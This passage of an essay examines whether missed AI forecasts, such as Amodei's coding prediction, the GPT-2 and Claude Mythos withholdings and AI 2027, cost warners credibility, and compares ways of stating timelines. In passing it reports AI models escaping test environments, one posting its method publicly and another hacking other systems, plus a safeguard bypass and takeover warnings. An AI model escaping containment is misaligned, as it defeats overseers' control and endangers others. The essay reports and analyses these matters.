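He didn't say whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code.

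Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets Amodei's forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic, and still finds it wrong. About seven months after the forecast, AI was writing around 90% of the code on a few of the company's teams, but closer to 50% of the code added to shared programs across the company. Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer pressed him, he said that it held "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood's writer was more concerned about this reluctance to admit an error than about the error itself, because Anthropic needs people to trust what it says about the dangers of its models.

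The number kept rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at more than 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic was still not claiming 90%. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had said in January that it was "pretty much 100%". That discrepancy is a good reason to prefer the company's published measurement to its employees' remarks.

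At least one reader became less critical of the forecast as time passed. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blogger recalls putting it in his calendar for a year later, expecting to laugh at it. By then, he thought AI might well be writing 90% of all new code, mostly for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. He was guessing, but his reaction suggests that a forecaster who is wrong by several months may lose little credibility if the technology is clearly moving in the predicted direction.

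Amodei made a bigger forecast in the same talk, and its dates are approaching. He had "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confidence that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two to four years (between 2027 and 2029). He said that if progress stopped, people would laugh at him for ten years.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Critics who accuse AI companies of false alarms usually start with GPT-2, a program OpenAI built to continue any text it was given. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would hold back the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation or spam, and it released a much smaller version instead.

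OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It gave no date or probability for any harm. Many people remember OpenAI calling the model "too dangerous to release", but the phrase does not appear in the announcement.

OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay probably doesn't explain the absence of harm, because other groups had released larger models since August. Some of the danger was real, as researchers working with OpenAI showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But people found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next size down, with average scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. The caution about GPT-2 itself therefore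 looks excessive. However, OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as such programs improved, and nine months without strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse could not test that prediction.

Three signers of the 2019 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software security flaws. This is close to a natural test of the cry-wolf effect, because some of the same people gave a similar warning seven years after the first, and the harm the first warned of had not happened.

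Many organisations took the second warning seriously. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that agreed to use the model for defence. They had better evidence this time. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in a test on the Firefox browser it produced 181 working attacks, against two for Anthropic's previous model. The developer Simon Willison expected that the caution was justified in this case, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. The partners also had little to lose, since Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free use.

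In June, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus described this as a repeat of an old trick, "Scare, hype, release", and pointed to the names on the GPT-2 announcement. But Anthropic had already said in April that it planned to release such models widely once it had better safeguards, so the release doesn't show that the warning was insincere. According to Fortune (2026), someone soon found a way around the safeguards, and the US government put export controls on both versions. The GPT-2 episode did not stop officials from treating Mythos as dangerous.

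### Forecasts that were too slow

Other forecasters expected too little of AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI with abilities like a human brain's, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050. Two years later she decided that this was too slow and moved the date to about 2040. Neither date has passed, so her original forecast does not count as a miss.

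Some forecasting panels made predictions that can already be checked. The first two rows of the table come from a forecasting contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021. The other rows come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The "superforecasters" in that tournament had excellent forecasting records on other subjects.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
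|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best AI score on a broad test of academic knowledge by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to superforecasters | 2.3% | It did so in July 2025 |
| The same chance, according to AI experts | 8.6% | It did so in July 2025 |

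People cite these examples because the errors were large, so they don't show how forecasters do on average. Like Pinker's failed predictions, they are about what AI can do, not whether it is dangerous. But they count against the idea that forecasts about AI always predict progress too early.

Forecasts that predict a technology too late tend to cause less public embarrassment than those that predict it too early. If a forecaster says 2050 and the technology arrives in 2030, people will pay more attention to the technology than to the missed date. The error may still do more harm, because anyone who relied on the forecast has twenty fewer years to prepare than they expected.

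### What sceptics say about the record

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong" in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He said that the pessimists had expected one model to start improving itself and leave its rivals behind, and that the leading models were instead performing about equally well and kept overtaking one another.

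Sacks did not name a forecast whose date had passed. AI 2027, the best-known story of this kind, still had more than two years left. His evidence made a single runaway leader look less likely, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) interpreted it that way. He also admitted that the situation "could change".

By November 2025, Sacks had a different objection. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires. When Amodei proposed new laws for the leading AI companies a year later, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

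A run of correct predictions can answer the objection that a forecaster has been wrong before, but not the objection that they have something to gain, because a company can profit from a true warning as well as a false one. Critics can also raise the second objection before any predicted date has been missed. In February 2019, some AI researchers dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a publicity stunt, before anyone could know whether the harm OpenAI warned about would occur.

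The science writer Philip Ball mainly makes the second objection. His article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* responds to Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September 2026 saying that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball notes that people have given such warnings for years, but thinks the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities". He complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best.

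Ioan Marc Jones, a writer for the campaign group Pull the Plug, combines the two. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) lists warnings of mass unemployment, imminent catastrophe and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass". The list also includes Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Musk's prediction of a man on Mars within ten. This is spillover, since Gates's mistake about email is no evidence about what Coxon saw at Anthropic. Several of the warnings also had no deadline. Jones links to a 2023 statement in which industry leaders and scientists called extinction from AI a risk without saying when it might happen.

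Jones calls the threat of AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure "very real", and he fears that exaggerated predictions will make people doubt it too. Ó hÉigeartaigh had the same worry in 2023, though he thought the people giving the warnings were sincere.

The suspicion of self-interest has some basis. Anthropic was worth almost a trillion dollars and preparing to sell shares to the public when it urged an industry-wide pause in June 2026, as Nolan (2026) pointed out. But self-interest doesn't explain why Coxon would give up a job at such a company.

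Another reason for disbelief, unrelated to records or money, is the tone of the warnings. The blogger Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that AI safety researchers mean what they say but thinks they sound far too calm. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and in Wennerberg's view he wrote it as if sharing a fun fact. Most people who believed that would be terrified, so listeners conclude that the researchers don't believe it. If Wennerberg is right, a perfect forecasting record would not fix the problem.

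### Whether people stopped listening

An open letter from July 2026 suggests that the missed dates did not badly damage AI risk warnings. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This shows that more insiders were willing to give a warning, but not that anyone outside the companies believed it.

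President Trump's behaviour is more informative, because his administration was hostile to Anthropic and had no wish to seem alarmed. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", AP reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. The word "hoax" implies deception, so his complaint was closer to the one about motives than to the one about failed forecasts. None of the predicted dates discussed here fell in the three weeks between the two statements, so something else must have changed his approach. The task force doesn't show that he now feared extinction, since a president can want to control a powerful technology for other reasons.

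Amodei called for slower development that September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported him. Amodei and Musk had two of the best-known missed dates in the field, but their views still made the news. Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists did not hurt him much either. On 9 September he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and Ball complains that the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball and Jones both think that journalists believe these people too easily. If they are right, the missed dates have not destroyed these speakers' credibility with journalists.

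In November Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also said in an interview that a takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until AI was much safer. Christiano is known for his technical work on training AI, and he spoke soon after METR's report on Anthropic, so people who took him seriously may have done so for those reasons, without thinking about anyone's forecasting record.

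Audiences differ, however. At a recent talk by a left-wing critic of technology, Wennerberg asked why people who campaign against data centres have so little to do with those who fear extinction, and the audience laughed.

Polls should be a better guide to what the wider public thinks. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

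| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared and then hardly moved, so the GPT-2 episode and Hinton's first deadline in 2021 did not leave the public relaxed about AI. But Pew asked the 2025 question in June, before the deadlines that Amodei and Musk missed. The question also covers every kind of worry, so someone who fears for their job but thinks talk of extinction is marketing would count as concerned, as would Jones. To measure trust in the people who warn, a poll would have to name or describe them and ask again after their dates had passed.

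### What the 2026 record can't show

Attention to the warnings might have grown even more if nobody had missed a date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rapid progress in AI raised the share of officials willing to act on a warning from 20% to 40%, while the missed dates lowered it by 5 percentage points. An observer would see a rise from 20% to 35% and might conclude that the missed dates had no effect. The true effect could be larger than in this example or close to zero.

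At least three other things changed in the same year. AI became much more capable, and people could check the danger Mythos posed. Alarming incidents also occurred, including one in which an early version of Mythos escaped from a closed test system and posted details of its method on public websites. And more of the warnings came from people inside AI companies. All three changes probably drew more attention to warnings, but they happened too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

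Surveys could provide better evidence if they started before the next predicted dates. Redwood's writer notes that Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Musk's new deadline and the AI 2027 scenario both end at the close of that year. Researchers could interview the same few thousand people before and after each date, asking which forecasts they had heard and whom they trusted. If trust fell among people who knew of a failed forecast but held steady among similar people who didn't, the failed forecast would be the likely cause. However, people who follow AI forecasts differ from those who don't, and they would also hear more of the other news about AI, which could affect their trust.

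An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could show one randomly chosen group the promises that failed, a second group the forecasts that were too slow, and a third group neither. Everyone would then read the same new warning, attributed either to one of those forecasters or to somebody else. Comparing the groups would show how much a wrong prediction reduces the credibility of the person who made it and how much it reduces the credibility of others, which the tornado studies could not measure. The researchers should also ask which precautions people would support, since people can distrust a forecaster and still want safety tests.

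The best evidence about officials would be what they said in private when deciding whether to act. Memos and minutes from the weeks before Trump announced his task force might show whether anyone brought up the failed predictions and whether doing so affected the decision.

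## Ways to state AI timelines and what each risks

Until someone runs such surveys and experiments, people who warn about AI must choose how to talk about its timing without knowing how much a missed date would hurt their credibility. Some publish a scenario with a year attached, and others publish probabilities and keep revising them. AI companies often say what they will do if a model shows a certain ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, decline to say when it will arrive.

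### One forecast in four forms

Suppose it is December 2026, and a researcher fears that AI will become able to shut down a national electricity grid without human help. The researcher puts the chance of this at 15% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2035. (All these figures are invented.) The most likely single year is 2028, and the median date is in 2029. The researcher could present this view in any of these forms:

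- **Dated scenario:** a story called "Blackout 2028", in which an AI shuts down a country's grid that autumn.
- **Probabilities:** the figures above, with new ones every three months.
- **Conditional warning:** "If an AI takes over a realistic copy of a grid in a test, expect a real attack within a year unless operators cut their control systems off from the internet."
- **No date:** "AI will be able to do this one day. Nobody knows when, so protect the grid now."

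| Form | What an observer at the end of 2028 could call a miss | Who would bear the cost | Reason for an official to act now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated scenario | No blackout | The researcher, and perhaps others who warn about AI | Strong, if the official finds the story believable |
| Probabilities | No single outcome, though a newspaper might quote 2028 alone and call it wrong | Mainly the researcher | Strong, because the official can weigh the chance against the cost of protection |
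| Conditional warning | An AI passed the test and no attack followed within a year, or an attack came without a passed test | Whoever chose the test, and the public if the attack came first | Enough to build the test and write a plan, but not to protect the grid yet |
| No date | Nothing | Nobody at first, though listeners may lose patience | Some, but no reason to put the grid ahead of other dangers |

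Under the invented numbers from the first section, a listener who had heard the 40% figure should lower their trust in the researcher from 50% to 40% if the predicted event hadn't happened by the end of 2028. A listener who had taken the story's title as a promise would lose all trust, although the researcher believed the same thing in both cases.

### A scenario with a year attached

AI 2027 is the best-known dated scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and argue that concrete ones let people judge years later who was right. They also found that writing out a whole story made them notice questions they had not considered. They compare this to the US military's war games about Taiwan.

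Daniel Kokotajlo published an earlier, simpler scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. The group says it got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Readers could not have credited him with these predictions if he had written only that AI would soon become important.

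Yudkowsky disliked the title "AI 2027" and wrote that it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, at the expense of "more cooperative actors". The loss of credibility would then spill over to others. Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before publication. In hindsight, he thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

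Another commenter thought the title "AI 2027" hardly mattered. They argued that if AI has plainly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will criticize the authors for choosing that year, and if it hasn't, calling the paper "AI 2029" would not have prevented the criticism. That is probably true of people who follow the technology. Among people who know only the title, a later year would at least have delayed the embarrassment and given the authors two more years to be right.

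### Probabilities and regular revisions

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for publishing a whole distribution of dates, because the evidence is too thin to settle on one and even forecasters known for early dates are very unsure. On Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's distribution gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Presidential terms are a useful unit for officials because they show who would be in charge.

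The AI Futures Project uses this form as well as the scenario. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier in spring 2026, they subtitled the post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Frequent revisions leave a record of what a forecaster believed at each point, so critics can't fairly treat the first date as the only one. Even so, newspapers covered the previous winter's revision as a retreat, so this protection is limited.

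Distributions are also hard to explain. One reader told Ord that explaining one to most friends would take an hour and a large napkin. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the three dates by which the forecaster thinks the event is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. For the invented grid forecast, these would be 2028, 2029 and 2034. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse most people even more.

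In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 reply to Ajeya Cotra's forecast, Yudkowsky mocks "dignifiedly wide" distributions that let a forecaster avoid being plainly wrong while keeping a median that came from bad reasoning. Some published ranges are wide. A reader of Ord's essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

But a forecaster who publishes a full distribution can still lose trust. The presidential figures give transformative AI a 63% chance of arriving by January 2033. If it hasn't arrived by then, a listener using the earlier invented numbers should lower their trust in the forecaster from 50% to about 29%. Yudkowsky's complaint applies better to forecasters who publish only the ends of a wide range.

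### Warnings tied to an ability or event

Developers' safety frameworks are the main real example of conditional warnings. A company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and says which safeguards it will add when a model has those abilities. Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Cotra thought the company had crossed by autumn 2026, works this way. The best argument for conditional warnings is that people take precautions when there is evidence that they need them, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040.

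Others want to use the same form for job losses. The newsletter Free Systems discusses policies that would commit AI companies to sharing their profits only if measured unemployment reached a certain level. People who expect mass unemployment and people who don't could both agree to such a policy, since the second group expects it never to take effect.

A real event can also persuade people when a forecast hasn't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a research firm held in July and August. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic AI because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and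 hacked other systems. Many participants were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds and gives no figures for the effect, so the incident may not explain all of it. Participants had also supported the proposed safety rules in July, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Still, someone who had named this kind of escape in advance as a reason for stricter rules would have been well placed to argue for them when it happened.

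A conditional warning can fail if its threshold is too low. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed strict requirements, including outside audits, for models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations. Meta had already released a model above that level, and no catastrophe followed. Critics can easily present a proposal like this as a failed prediction.

The threshold can also come too late. In the grid example, an attack may follow within a year of the test, so the test gives too little warning if operators need two years to protect their systems. An official should therefore ask how long the precautions would take and, if the warning would be too short, choose an earlier sign of danger. People may also dispute whether a company has crossed its threshold, especially when the company holds most of the evidence, as Anthropic did when METR studied its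 research.

### Refusing to name a date

The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) says only that superintelligence may arrive within "years or decades". On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* compares the pair to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who waits for a date will not act.

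Yudkowsky gave a more technical reason in his reply to Cotra. As researchers learn more about building AI, they need less computing power to do it, while the power available keeps growing, so at some point they will have enough. Predicting when requires knowing how quickly their knowledge will grow and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires, and nobody knows either. Similarly, he says, an expert in October 2019 could have said that a pandemic would come eventually, but not that it would start the next month.

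He was less cautious in 1999, when he wrote as a teenager that the most realistic estimate for AI improving itself far beyond human ability was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He mentions these forecasts reluctantly in the 2021 essay because he dislikes people who treat their own early mistakes as proof that nobody else can do better.

An official can act on an undated warning if acting too early costs much less than acting too late. Suppose protecting the grid takes two years. Starting now instead of a year from now costs an extra $50 million, and going without protection in 2029 would cost $1 billion on average if the dangerous AI existed by then. Starting now makes sense if the chance that the AI will exist by then is above 5%, so the official needs only good reason to think it is, not the researcher's figure of 55%. But an official who can fund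 only one project would have to compare the grid with other dangers, and an undated warning doesn't help with that.

The refusal is also only partial. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, calls the timing highly uncertain in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, but says that two or five years would not surprise it and more than twenty would. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He has conceded that his behaviour implies a median estimate well before 2050.

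One critic told him that hints like these add up to a median of about 2028 to 2030, and that if AI able to destroy humanity came after 2037, the hints would look worse than Cotra's explicit forecast. The complaint is fair, because a speaker who only hints at a date can influence listeners as a forecaster does, then deny having made a forecast if the date passes. The speaker also can't fairly claim much credit if the hint is right.

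The company Mechanize goes further and calls Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" in an essay that S.K. reposts with comments in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Mechanize has an interest in the argument, because it is answering people who think its own work will destroy the world. It is criticizing the pair's claims about what AI will want, not when it will arrive, but a warning with no date has a similar weakness because listeners have no agreed point at which to stop believing it.

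### Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice after 2026

In 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised campaigners to admit that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, but to say that it was quite likely more than a decade away. This falls somewhere between refusing to give a date and making a forecast. He wanted them then to explain that people had to discuss the danger anyway, because it might come sooner, choices made now would have lasting effects, and the problems needed far more work than they were getting.

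The admission of ignorance still seems sound, given how often the AI Futures Project has changed its dates since. But "quite likely more than a decade" was itself a forecast, for some time after 2033. It could still prove right, but it looks much weaker after the progress of 2026. An official who remembered only that phrase might have put off work in 2023 that now seems urgent. The advice would be safer today if campaigners said that the danger might be a few years or more than a decade away, and that some preparations have to start now in either case.

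Ó hÉigeartaigh also urged campaigners to stay on good terms with researchers who study AI's present harms, partly because he thought those researchers would probably look right in five years. Many of their proposals, such as outside testing and legal liability for AI companies, would also help against more distant dangers. Supporting those rules is useful even if the feared AI arrives much later than expected.

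### Dates that are too late

Cotra's 2020 report shows how a late median can mislead people even when the full forecast contains a warning. Its median for transformative AI was about 2050, but it also gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Open Philanthropy, which according to Astral Codex Ten probably had most of the money in the field, had asked for the report, and it was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. A funder who planned around the median would have seen little need to hurry, even though the 10% chance was a good reason to start preparing at once.

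Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the Bio Anchors report with predicting the current AI boom, but judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. There is no clear evidence on whether the late median delayed anyone's preparations. Other forecasters changed their minds even faster. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community's estimate for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2033 in 2023, cutting the expected wait from 28 years to 10. Anyone who had scheduled twenty years of safety research in 2021 would have had to redo the plan, even though no predicted date had passed and no newspaper had reported a failed forecast.

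One reader of Ord's essay argued that people should mostly prepare for early dates, because work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. That seems right for protecting a grid or testing models, but it is less convincing for someone who gives up a career or a long project. In Ord's example, a book with a 1 in 5 chance of appearing too late to matter still keeps 80% of its expected value.

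### Whether stated dates change what people want

Campaigners who give an early date for AI risk missing it, and the most direct test so far suggests that an early date doesn't make people demand action. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, with "transformative AI" arriving in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no timeline. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three timelines taken together raised concern about unemployment from technology, but earlier dates generally did not raise it more than later ones. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

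UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable than a date two years away. They did not test this explanation, and a significant result for one date but not another doesn't prove that the two had different effects. People might also respond differently now that AI can do much more than it could in early 2024.

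A detailed story may work better than a bare date. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had Americans spend a few minutes writing, with an AI's help, about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. The problem felt closer to them than to people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 standard deviations in an experiment on cuts to science funding and 0.38 in one on cyberattacks against satellites. Support for action rose by 0.16 in the first experiment (1,007 people) and 0.54 in the second (894 people), but differences in how support was measured may explain part of the gap. Neither experiment was about AI risk or varied a date, but the results suggest that making a danger feel close changes opinions much more on some subjects than on others.

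It may be hard to get people to act on warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They think AI 2027 got media attention but didn't necessarily move the public to act, because people underestimate how fast exponential growth can be and so find the story unrealistic.

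A more interested audience can react strongly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unrestrained AI development rose from 50% to 70% among people surveyed at a Harvard book talk. Those who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their views more. The attendees had chosen to come and were already very worried, so their responses are weak evidence about the general public.

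None of these studies measured trust after a missed AI date. Menon and Zhang surveyed people once, in 2024, and did not ask those who had read "2026" what they thought of such forecasts once that year came. On the existing evidence, giving an early date seems to win little public support for new policies, which weakens the case for risking one. An early date may still matter to officials and company employees, whose decisions depend more on timing, but nobody has run the same experiment on them.
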